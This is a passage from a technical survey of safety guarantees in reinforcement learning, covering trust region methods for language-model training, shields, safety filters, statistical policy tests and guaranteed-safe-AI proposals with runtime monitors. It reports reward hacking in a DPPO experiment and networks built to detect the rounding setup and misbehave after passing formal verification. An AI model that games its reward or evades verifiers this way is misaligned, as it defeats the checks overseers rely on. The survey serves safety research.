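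They recommend checking the assumption by watching for an acceptance rate above 70%. By their own argument, however, a single rejected answer refutes the assumption, and at a rate of 70%, three answers in ten broke the limit. The rate may still be a useful sign of healthy training.

The paper also proves a bound without the assumption, which takes the predicted gain and subtracts the rejection rate and the total variation between whole answers. This bound still requires a limit on the surrogate's error for the accepted answers. The version that requires no assumption about other contexts grows exponentially with answer length. If the logarithm of each token's probability ratio can be as large as 0.01, one factor in it reaches about 6 × 10¹⁷ for an answer of 4,096 tokens.

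Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME25, the 2025 edition of a difficult American school competition. PPO's clipping made training less stable than using unclipped ratios. Masking kept the mismatch between the programs bounded and the test score rising, whether it limited the maximum KL divergence to 0.05 or the average KL divergence over an answer to 0.001. Training failed when the researchers used either limit alone and doubled it, but it worked when they applied both doubled limits together.

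These results support using masking in practice, at least for one model and one kind of task. They don't support the theorem, because the threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the divergence in the worked example. For a 4,096-token answer, the bounds that use only this threshold are all about 2,600.

### Divergence limits for each token

In February 2026, Qi and colleagues proposed DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), which keeps PPO's structure but replaces its limit on the probability ratio. That ratio can be high for a rare token even if hardly any probability has moved, and it can stay within the limit after a large change. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.8, a change of 0.19, the ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual clipping interval. DPPO stops pushing a token's probability further once the estimated divergence in its context exceeds a threshold.

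For rewards of size at most ξ, the theory gives two bounds. The first subtracts 2ξT(T − 1)D² from the surrogate, where D is now the largest total variation in any context. The second subtracts 4ξ times the expected sum of the total variations along the answer. This bound doesn't use a maximum over contexts, so it avoids the problem of rare contexts.

But the second bound can never guarantee an improvement. Each token adds the reward times (r − 1) to the surrogate, and the average absolute value of r − 1 is twice the total variation, so the surrogate is at most 2ξ times the same sum, which is half the penalty. The bound does limit how much an update can reduce performance, but the total variation between whole answers gives a limit at least as tight.

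The program doesn't compute the full total variation, because storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes too much memory. A binary approximation groups all tokens except the sampled one, which reduces the total variation to the change in the sampled token's probability. Another approximation tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately. Neither can overestimate the true divergence, but both can underestimate it. If the sampled token keeps its probability of 0.1 while the remaining 0.9 moves from one token to another, the binary estimate is zero and the total variation is 0.9. The 20-token version would detect this change, and in one training run the 20 tokens held at least 99.4% of the probability on average.

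Most of the large experiments used a threshold of 0.2 on the binary total variation, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. With these settings, the first bound's penalty is about 21 million times the maximum reward. The threshold would also allow the drop in a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.8 that Qi and colleagues use to illustrate the danger of clipping.

In tests on Qwen3-8B-Base and several set-ups of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO nevertheless trained more steadily than GRPO and scored higher on AIME24 and AIME25. It beat GRPO even when only GRPO used a technique that makes the trainer reuse the generator's choice of subnetworks.

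Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended conversation to maximize the score from a second model that imitates human preferences. DPPO raised this score from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but performance on a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, fell. They attribute the drop to reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit flaws in the reward. A guarantee of monotonic improvement covers only the measured reward, so even a perfect guarantee would have allowed the drop in benchmark performance.

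### Stricter limits for early tokens

Early tokens can affect more of a response than late ones because more tokens follow them. In June 2026, Mao, Zhou and colleagues proposed CPPO, a method that accounts for this, in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Their error bound weights the divergence at token t in proportion to T − t, the number of tokens still to come.

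CPPO gives each token a weight w that falls steadily from 1 at the start of the answer to 0.8 at the end. Each token's weighted divergence must stay below a threshold δ, so a δ of 0.2 limits the unweighted divergence to 0.2 for the first token and 0.25 for the last. CPPO also has a budget b for the average weighted divergence so far. Suppose δ is 0.15, b is 0.015, and ten early tokens with weights close to 1 have a total weighted divergence of 0.25. The budget for those tokens was 10 × 0.015 = 0.15, so the next token's limit drops by the excess of 0.10, from 0.15 to 0.05.

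If every token and every prefix keeps to these limits, the penalty is at most

2ξT(T − 1) · (δ/0.8) · b.

With a threshold of 0.2 and a budget of 0.02, this penalty is an eighth of DPPO's, but at 16,384 tokens it is still about 2.7 million times the maximum reward.

The program also departs from the theorem by using the 20-token approximation, which Mao and colleagues say is not the exact guarantee. For models with only basic pretraining, they let the budget rise to as much as twice its minimum when an answer's divergences were high, so the limit loosened where the policies differed most. As with PPO's clipping, updates from other tokens can still push a masked token's probability further through the shared weights.

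The comparison covers four Qwen3 models and the AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. "Base" marks the models that have had only basic pretraining. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts.

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B Base | 8B Base | 30B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
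| Masking by maximum KL | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Masking by average KL | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO scored highest on every model. It used the same divergence estimate and basic threshold as DPPO, so its advantage over DPPO should come from the weights and the budget. When Mao and colleagues shuffled the position-dependent thresholds among the tokens, performance fell, which suggests that their order matters. Each method's score comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same competitions, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic for all methods.

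Masking by the maximum, the version closest to Li and colleagues' theorem, did worse than masking by the average on all four models. On the largest model, it scored 18 points below GRPO. That model wrote the longest answers, up to about 16,000 tokens, and rounding can also change which of its subnetworks run. Both factors would make the maximum rule reject more answers, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

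### Generalized PPO

The October proposal treats PPO and DPPO as members of one family. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, consider f-divergences, which average some function f of the probability ratio. Total variation and KL divergence are both f-divergences. Their theorem replaces the squared total variation in TRPO's bound with any suitable f-divergence, giving a penalty of

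4ξγ/(C(1 − γ)²) · (largest divergence in any context),

where ξ is the largest advantage and C depends on the choice of f. For KL divergence, C is 2, and the result is the TRPO theorem with Pinsker's inequality. But the formula keeps the discount factor, so the penalty is infinite when γ = 1. It provides no guarantee for undiscounted training on long answers.

The program estimates the divergence in one of three ways. The single-sample estimate applies f to the sampled token's ratio, as PPO in effect does. The atomic estimate multiplies that by the token's old probability, and the binary estimate is the one DPPO uses. The atomic estimate constrains rare tokens very little. With KL divergence and the threshold of about 0.22 that Cai and colleagues used, it never blocks an increase, however large, for a token whose old probability was 0.01. A separate cap of 10 on the ratio limits such increases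 instead.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with answers of up to 20,000 tokens and tested it on four mathematics and four coding benchmarks. The averages for the versions with total variation and KL divergence were:

| Divergence | Estimate | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | single-sample (GRPO) | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| Total variation | binary (DPPO) | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| Total variation | atomic | 36.3 | 54.9 |
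| KL | single-sample | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| KL | binary | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| KL | atomic | 41.5 | 59.7 |

Every version that accounts for the token's old probability beat the single-sample estimate of the same divergence, which agrees with the evidence for DPPO. The ranking among the better versions is less certain. For total variation, the binary and atomic estimates are both proportional to the change in the sampled token's probability, so the two rules differ by at most a factor of two in the threshold, yet their mathematics scores differ by 2.7 points. The best version leads DPPO by 2.5 points in mathematics, but a different threshold or another training run might erase that lead. Its 5.9-point lead in coding is harder to explain that way.

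## Safety filters and statistical tests that treat the network as a black box

The bounds behind TRPO and CPO depend on how far an update moves the policy, which is hard to control in a neural network, and Lagrangian methods react only after a violation. Two other kinds of guarantee require no assumptions about the network or how it was trained, so function approximation cannot invalidate them. A safety filter, or shield, checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks or corrects any that it cannot show to be safe. A statistical test uses recorded data to evaluate a finished policy and accepts it only if it is very probably better than the old one. However, the filter needs a world model (a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the agent's actions), and the test needs a great deal of data.

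### A shield on a grid of eight cells

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield from a safety rule and a world model before training starts. Suppose a robot moves up, down, left or right on this grid, one cell at a time, and must never fall down the stairwell. The floor in B3 is wet, so the robot may slide right whatever it does there.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
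|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dry | dry | dry | dry |
| B | dry | dry | wet | stairwell |

The calculation works backwards from the stairwell, B4. It first looks for cells where every action might lead to B4. B3 is such a cell, so it joins B4 on a list of cells to avoid. The next round looks for cells where every action might lead to B3 or B4 and finds none, so the list is complete. The shield then blocks every action that might lead to a listed cell: down from A4, down from A3, and right from B2. The first could drop the robot straight into the stairwell, while the other two could lead to B3, which is not itself forbidden but has no safe way out.

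If the robot starts outside B3 and B4 and the model includes every transition that can occur, the robot never falls, whatever the network proposes. This is because every allowed action leads to a cell off the list, and every such cell has at least one allowed action. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields block no more than necessary. For each blocked action, there is some environment that fits the model in which no later choice could rule out a violation once the action was taken.

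Their water tank example shows how far ahead a shield may have to plan. The tank holds 100 litres, and the inflow can reach 2 litres per second. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The calculation covers 602 combinations of conditions and takes less than a second.

Shields also work with deep networks. In a driving simulation, a DQN agent with a shield never crashed, while one without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance. However, the network's only input was the screen image, while the shield got its information directly from the game simulator. A real robot has only its sensors, so a guarantee would also have to cover sensor errors.

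### When the model is wrong

Suppose someone spills water in A4, so the robot may now slip downwards from there. The model still lists the cell as dry, so the shield lets the robot in, and it can fall without ever taking a blocked action. The theorem excludes this case because, in Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield does not have to meet any further requirements once the environment does something the model rules out.

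This kind of shield depends on which transitions are possible but not on how likely they are, so it blocks the same three actions whether the robot slides once in ten steps or once in a thousand. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) similarly states that an agent that cannot observe the full state may break the rule if the model's graph of possible transitions differs from the real one.

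Forbidding every risk is often too strict, so other shields permit a small probability of violation. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the agent's total probability of violation, and each risk the agent takes uses up part of that limit. Suppose that the robot may have at most a 5% chance of falling during the whole trip, and that it slides and falls from B3 with probability 0.1. At B2, the shield then lets the robot enter B3 with a probability of at most one half, since 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

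Errors in the probabilities now matter. If the estimate of 0.1 came from 100 observed steps and the true probability is 0.18, the robot's risk of falling is 9%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead plan for the worst probability consistent with the data. At 95% confidence, a standard bound for 100 steps allows a probability of up to about 0.22. The robot may then enter B3 only 23% of the time, and its true risk is about 4%. They prove that such a shield is safe with the chosen confidence and permits every policy that is safe in all the models consistent with the data. In their experiments, shields based on single estimates could exceed the permitted risk.

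They assume that data already exist from earlier operation or a simulator. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead updates the model while the agent learns. In most of its environments, the agent had about as many violations as with a shield computed from the true model. The first update tended to change the shield the most, which suggests that the agent first explored under a poor shield.

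*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world. Shielded agents crossing a slippery floor beside lava had few violations when the permitted risk was 0.01 or 0.001. An agent without a shield learned the task reasonably well but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. The model can be generated this way only when the environment is itself a program.

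### A learned safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built a filter for systems with no ready-made model. A small network learns how each action changes a safety signal c, such as a temperature or a position:

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa

Here a is the action, and g(s), the network's output, gives the signal's sensitivity to it. If the predicted signal exceeds the limit C, the filter makes the smallest correction that brings it back:

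a* = a − λg, with λ = max(0, (gᵀa + c − C)/gᵀg).

The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.9 and there is a wall at 1. The network estimates that a velocity of 1 moves the ball by 0.1 before the next decision. If the agent proposes a velocity of 1, the predicted position is 0.95, so λ = 0.05/0.01 = 5 and the filter cuts the velocity to 0.5. If the ball then moves twice as far as predicted, it reaches 0.95, which is past the limit but short of the wall. If it moves four times as far, it would reach 1.05, which is beyond the wall.

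Dalal and colleagues trained the networks on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, then trained agents to move a ball or steer a spaceship in four simulated tasks. They counted no violations with the filter in any of ten runs per task. Penalizing the agent for approaching the walls did not prevent violations. But the count excludes the random episodes, which ended whenever the agent crossed a limit. The proof also covers only the correction formula and gives no bound on the error of the learned model. Testing the model's accuracy on held-out data, the usual check, would not have revealed a dangerous model, because more accurate networks did not necessarily make better filters. The variety of actions in the training data mattered more.

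*Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) repeated the four tasks with the same kind of linear model and measured the percentage of training episodes that ended in a violation even after the correction. DDPG and SAC are standard algorithms for continuous actions, and Dalal and colleagues had used DDPG.

| Task | DDPG with correction | SAC with correction | Brahmanage and colleagues' method |
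|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, one dimension | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball, three dimensions | 16.0 | 23.2 | 0.4 |
| Spaceship, corridor | 54.3 | 23.7 | 12.1 |
| Spaceship, arena | 51.7 | 13.6 | 10.8 |

Brahmanage and colleagues point out that a correction based on an approximate model can still produce an unsafe action. The spaceship is harder to keep safe because its engines control force rather than velocity, so a late correction may not stop it in time. The two experiments may also have differed in their safety margins or training data, and these possible causes have not been tested separately. The 2018 result evidently does not hold for the method in general.

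### Violations with and without a filter

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) ran the main comparison of filters that use exact models, in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tested three kinds of filter on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor drone that had to hover in a vertical plane. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for any safe one, projection moves it to the nearest safe one, and masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions. All three used the same set of safe states. From any state in this set, some action always keeps the drone inside the set despite bounded disturbances.

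The table gives averages over 30 episodes with the trained quadrotor policies. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Violation rate without filter | Violation rate with either filter | Reward without filter | Reward with replacement | Reward with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
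| TD3 | 0.95 | 0.00 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| SAC | 0.96 | 0.00 | −0.88 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

For three of the four algorithms, the filter eliminated the violations and greatly improved the reward. PPO with discrete actions ended up safe without a filter, and projection made its reward much worse. The filters also prevented all violations during training, while the unfiltered algorithms committed some.

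This guarantee passes all three tests of survival. The theorem covers the program that Krasowski and colleagues ran, it rules out every violation, and they observed none. But they drew the disturbances from exactly the range that the filter assumed, so the experiment could not show what happens when the model is wrong.

The filter is practical only if someone can compute the safe set. The quadrotor has six state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues say that one step in their calculation requires too much computation for systems with many more. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, another way to compute safe sets, is infeasible above four variables. Faster methods restrict the shape of the sets. Engineers can simplify the model as long as it still covers everything the real system might do, but this makes the filter more cautious. An overcautious filter might only allow a car to stand at the side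 of the road. For driving, designers often weaken the guarantee so that it excludes only accidents the car causes.

Physical tests are less common than simulations. Among the studies they surveyed, Krasowski and colleagues found experiments with robot arms and a small-scale racing car, but few real-world applications overall and little work on complex systems with many variables.

### How often the network relies on its filter

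A filter can keep an agent safe even when its network often outputs forbidden actions. Brahmanage and colleagues measured how often this happened on eight simulated robot tasks, where exact formulas limited joint movement. With ordinary projection, between 3% and 98% of the network's outputs during training broke the limits, depending on the task and the algorithm. For one version of the half-cheetah, the rate was 74% with DDPG and 47% with SAC.

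Projection can keep the network from learning the limits because it may turn many proposals into the same allowed action. A small change in the proposal then doesn't change the reward, so the gradient is zero. Brahmanage and colleagues instead train a second network to convert the policy's output into allowed actions, and project only the actions that still break the limits. This cut the share of proposals that break the limits to between 0.01% and 5%, with similar returns.

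Krasowski and colleagues found a simpler remedy in subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened. For PPO with continuous actions and replacement, the penalty lowered the share of replaced actions from 23% to 10% and improved the reward from −0.39 to −0.28. Even so, Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a shield must stay on after training, because the final policy is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

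### Testing a candidate policy on held-out data

High-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas described in a 2015 doctoral thesis, needs records of past episodes instead of a world model. It splits the records in two and uses the first part to train a candidate policy by any method. It then uses the second part to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return. The candidate replaces the old policy only if this bound exceeds the old policy's return.

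The held-out episodes come from the old policy, so the program has to reweight them. It multiplies each episode's return by the probability ratios of all its actions, which gives more weight to episodes that the candidate would produce more often.

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and the old policy's return is 0.60. Episodes last ten steps, and the candidate raises no action's probability by more than 20%, so the weights are at most 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. On 1,000 held-out episodes, the candidate's weighted average is 0.65. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the number of episodes n and the largest possible value b, gives a lower bound of

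0.65 − b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) = 0.65 − 6.2 × 0.039 = 0.41

at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The test rejects the candidate, although it may well be better than the old policy. With the same average, acceptance would require about 23,000 episodes.

A tighter bound by Maurer and Pontil also accounts for how much the weighted returns vary. If their standard deviation is 0.4, 3,000 episodes are enough. Long tasks remain a problem, as they were for trust region bounds. If episodes last 100 steps, the weights can reach 83 million, and the test based on Hoeffding's inequality would need more than 10¹⁸ episodes.

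The guarantee requires that episodes are independent, that the old policy's action probabilities are known, and that the old policy sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. Dalal and colleagues object that the records of real systems rarely come from a policy that anyone can describe mathematically, because people or complicated software usually control those systems.

The environment must also stay the same. A heating controller that passes the test on winter data may do badly in summer.

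Repeated testing weakens the guarantee too. If engineers test 20 candidates that are all slightly worse than the old policy, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. They can keep the total risk at 5% by limiting the risk in each test to 0.25%, but with Hoeffding's inequality this doubles the number of episodes required per test.

### The error in a published safety guarantee

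Other methods build the statistical caution into the training itself. SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) copies the old policy's probability for any action that the data contain too rarely in a given state. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), by Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, relaxes this rule. Soft-SPIBB allows a change to any action but limits the total in each state:

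Σₐ e(s, a) · |π′(a | s) − π(a | s)| ≤ ε

The estimated error e(s, a) shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the data contain action a in state s. Nadjahi and colleagues claimed that their algorithms were provably safe, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) repeated the claim.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the proof rests on a false assumption. The proof assumes that the expected error at the next step is at most κ times the current error, for some constant κ below 1/γ. Suppose the only action in a state leads to one of four final states with equal probability. If the data contain 1,000 visits to the first state, each final state gets about 250. The error in a final state is then √(1,000/250) = 2 times the error in the first state, but with γ = 0.95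 the proof allows a factor of at most about 1.05. With n final states, the expected error grows by a factor of at least √n, so more data do not help. In randomly generated problems with discount factors above 0.6, Scholl and colleagues never found a case where the assumption held for every state and action.

The 2019 paper contained another theorem that did not need this assumption but required the new policy to favour actions with higher estimated values. The algorithms were sure to meet this condition only if they stopped after one round of improvement. Scholl and colleagues made it an explicit constraint, so in every state the new policy's actions must have an average estimated value at least as high as the old policy's. They also replaced the value estimates with plain averages of observed returns, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent quantities and they saw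 no way to apply it to the original estimates.

With these changes, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, no state's value falls by more than εG/(1 − γ), where G is the largest possible absolute return. The guarantee requires the observed returns for each state and action to be independent. This is hard to achieve in one long recording because returns that start a few steps apart share most of their rewards.

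### How much data the repaired guarantee needs

Scholl and colleagues tested the guarantee on Wet Chicken, a problem with 25 states and five actions in which the reward rises as a boat nears a waterfall, but the boat has to start again if it goes over. The old policy's performance was 29.5, and they chose settings that guaranteed at least 21.5 with 99% confidence. The table gives the average over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

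| Recorded steps | Repaired algorithm, Hoeffding | Repaired algorithm, Maurer and Pontil |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 |

The best possible performance is 43.1, so the worst runs get less than halfway there even after a million steps. No run fell below the guaranteed level, which Scholl and colleagues take as a sign that the bounds may be too loose.

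The original SPIBB has a valid guarantee but needs far more data. To limit the loss to 8 with 95% confidence, it requires about 2.07 million records of an action in a given state before the policy may change there. (Scholl and colleagues print 1.83 million, which corresponds to only 5% confidence.) Covering all 125 state-action pairs would take at least 258 million steps.

In a separate comparison, Scholl and colleagues chose the settings for performance alone. SPIBB worked best when it required only seven records. The repaired algorithm worked best when δ was 1, so its guarantee holds with a probability of at least zero. The best-performing variant in the SPIBB family has no safety theorem. It limits increases in the probability of uncertain actions but not decreases.

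These theorems rely on counts of how often each action appears in each state, so they don't carry over to a network that rarely receives exactly the same state twice. Researchers have tried versions for continuous states, but without a proof of safety.

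## Guaranteed safe AI proposals and the assumptions they rest on

The quadrotor filter that Krasowski and colleagues tested met its guarantee because engineers knew the drone's equations and the size of the disturbances. Some researchers want such guarantees for far more capable systems, including ones that diagnose diseases or screen DNA orders. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of proposals.

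Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a system that could do serious harm. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Even a long record without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. A car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and the record stops being good evidence if other drivers start to behave differently around the car.

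### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the model, in a form other people can check. This evidence may be a proof that no violation is possible, an upper limit on the probability of one, or an estimate that provably approaches such a limit with more computing time.

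For the delivery robot, the world model might describe how quickly the robot brakes and how people move on the ramp. The specification might allow at most one collision in a million trips, and the verifier would check each route before the robot followed it. The AI that proposes the routes can be a neural network that nobody understands, because only the routes have to pass the check.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

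| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models, possibly machine-written, that experts test or fully audit | A provably sound simplification of physical laws, or a specification that must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges, or plain language that an AI interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties, or formal rules with learned or AI-written parts | Comprehensive hand-written rules, or everything people might want in every context |
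| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or increasingly thorough tests | Searches that would eventually cover every input | A sound limit on the probability of failure, at best with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a search can be stopped at any time with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered. The quadrotor filter would reach level 9 for verification, but its specification would reach only about level 3 because it covers one limited property.

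### Guarantees about effects

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. It might prove that a chatbot never prints a telephone number, but not that the chatbot's advice never gets anyone hurt, because that depends on what people do with the advice.

Improvement theorems for training don't provide this kind of guarantee either. TRPO's theorem compares the expected returns of two policies but does not establish that either is acceptable. If a robot injures someone every day before an update and every other day after it, its expected return may well have risen as the theorem guarantees, but the robot is still unsafe. CPO's theorem comes closer because it limits an expected cost, but that limit applies only to the average and covers only the harms the designer included in the cost.

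TRPO's theorem holds for any fixed set of states and transition probabilities, so it doesn't require a description of the environment. This resembles the top level of the world model scale, where a specification must hold in every possible world. This generality explains much of the bound's looseness, because the penalty has to allow for worlds in which one wrong action ruins the next hundred steps. A world model can exclude such worlds, which permits a much tighter guarantee, but the guarantee fails if the robot is in one of them.

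### Whether the model can match the world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software testing library and gave Dalrymple and colleagues feedback on their paper. The main objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that someone who proves an AI is safe according to a model still has to convince others that the model matches reality, so the proof only shifts the problem to justifying the model. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, working out directly what could go wrong and why.

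Experience with verified software supports the distinction. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check every possible state of its landing computer for design errors. This check could not guarantee a safe descent or rule out a defective transistor.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models can be wrong and want the guarantee to reflect this. If a model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that is 99% over ten steps, 90% over a hundred and 37% over a thousand. Longer tasks therefore weaken this guarantee, as they do trust region bounds. The value of ε also has to be estimated from experience, since no proof can supply it.

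Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a model accurate enough to carry out one harmful plan may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every route to harm. An AI's ability to predict events also doesn't give people a model they can audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where human behaviour is involved.

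The best reply is that a model can be sound without being precise. The model can allow for each person on the ramp moving in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, rather than predict where they will walk. A route that is safe in all these cases is safe whatever people do, as long as nobody exceeds that speed. Raising the limit to 8 metres per second would cover almost everyone, but the robot might then never find a route it could prove safe.

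The two sides are far apart on DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI verifying that the risk from a requested sequence stays below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Supporters answer that nobody needs to simulate a whole body. A program could reject any sequence that encodes a protein that might help a virus enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which may be acceptable. But this easier check proves a narrower claim than the original specification, which also covers toxic chemicals and other harmful substances, because a sequence can encode a toxin without helping a virus enter a cell.

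Supporters also restrict the approach to well-understood domains that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains, and exclude open conversation with a chatbot. This makes the proposal much more plausible, but it weakens the argument for its urgency, which rests on AI systems that can do almost anything. The restricted approach can cover such systems only if people keep them contained and let them act solely through narrow tasks with verified outputs. It is unclear how much useful work they could do that way.

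A model may predict well without capturing cause and effect. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes between learning that poor visibility accompanies more collisions and knowing how safety would change if visibility got worse. Suppose human drivers slow down in fog and rarely crash. A model trained on their journeys could correctly predict few crashes in fog, but badly mislead the designers of a car that doesn't slow down.

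### Monitors, backups and short horizons

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking the world model while the system runs. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and, if they disagree, hands control to a simpler backup. Switching the system off is not always enough, since a moving car still needs something to bring it to a safe stop.

A monitor is useful even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor partly tests whether it is.

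A backup can also make verification easier, because the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still rescue the system after the AI's next step, not that the AI will always behave safely. Suppose the delivery robot approaches a wall at 2 metres per second and makes one decision per second. Braking slows it by 1 metre per second each second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. At 4 metres from the wall, the verifier can leave the AI in control for another second, because the backup would still have enough room to stop the robot. At 3 metres, the backup has to take over immediately.

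If the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well, the robot needs 4 metres to stop. The backup still starts braking with 2 metres left, so the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. The monitor may have had nothing to detect before then, because the model was wrong about braking and the robot had not braked yet.

Developers can also verify the AI for a limited period and require a new check before it continues. This makes each proof easier but doesn't by itself remove the accumulated risk. Ten periods of a hundred steps have the same 37% as one period of a thousand steps, unless the checks between them reveal errors in the model and developers correct them.

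### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

A guarantee can also fail inside the computer. Many proofs about neural networks treat weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers store them as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Suppose a network decides whether a vehicle should stop by computing

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 − 0.5

and stopping if the result is positive. With real numbers the result is 0.5, so the vehicle stops. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, the computer can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. The result is −0.5, and the vehicle drives on. If the computer subtracts the two large numbers first and then adds 1, it gets 0.5 again. A proof that the vehicle stops would be correct for real numbers and for one order of operations, but wrong for the other.

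*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses sums like this one to distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier correctly bounds the result in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, where it bounds what the deployed network computes. Careful rounding inside the verifier does not guarantee practical soundness. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks lower and upper limits through the calculation, but these are certain to contain the deployed result only if the verifier accounts for the order of operations that produces the extremes. On parallel hardware, the order may change from run to run. The mismatch between the two programs in language-model training has the same cause.

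Szász and colleagues then built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations and change their behaviour in a chosen environment. Such a network can pass verification and still misclassify most inputs once deployed, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this.

An attacker built these networks, so they don't show how often rounding breaks a proof by accident. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined both cases with a formally verified certifier for image classifiers. The certifier computes a limit L on how fast the gap between the winning class and any other class can shrink as the image changes. If the gap is 2, L is 5 and the permitted change has size 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 1.5, so the classification is safe. The certifier calculates this exactly, but its proof assumes that the network also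 computes exactly.

On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. For changes of standard size, a search through the certified test images found no false certificates, because rounding errors were tiny compared with the certifier's safety margins.

Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the network that classifies handwritten digits, and changed the output layer to cancel the addition. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in single precision, rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and the cancellation does not remove them. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of these, the search found a permitted change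 that altered the classification. In similar networks for clothing and for photographs of objects, the search refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates.

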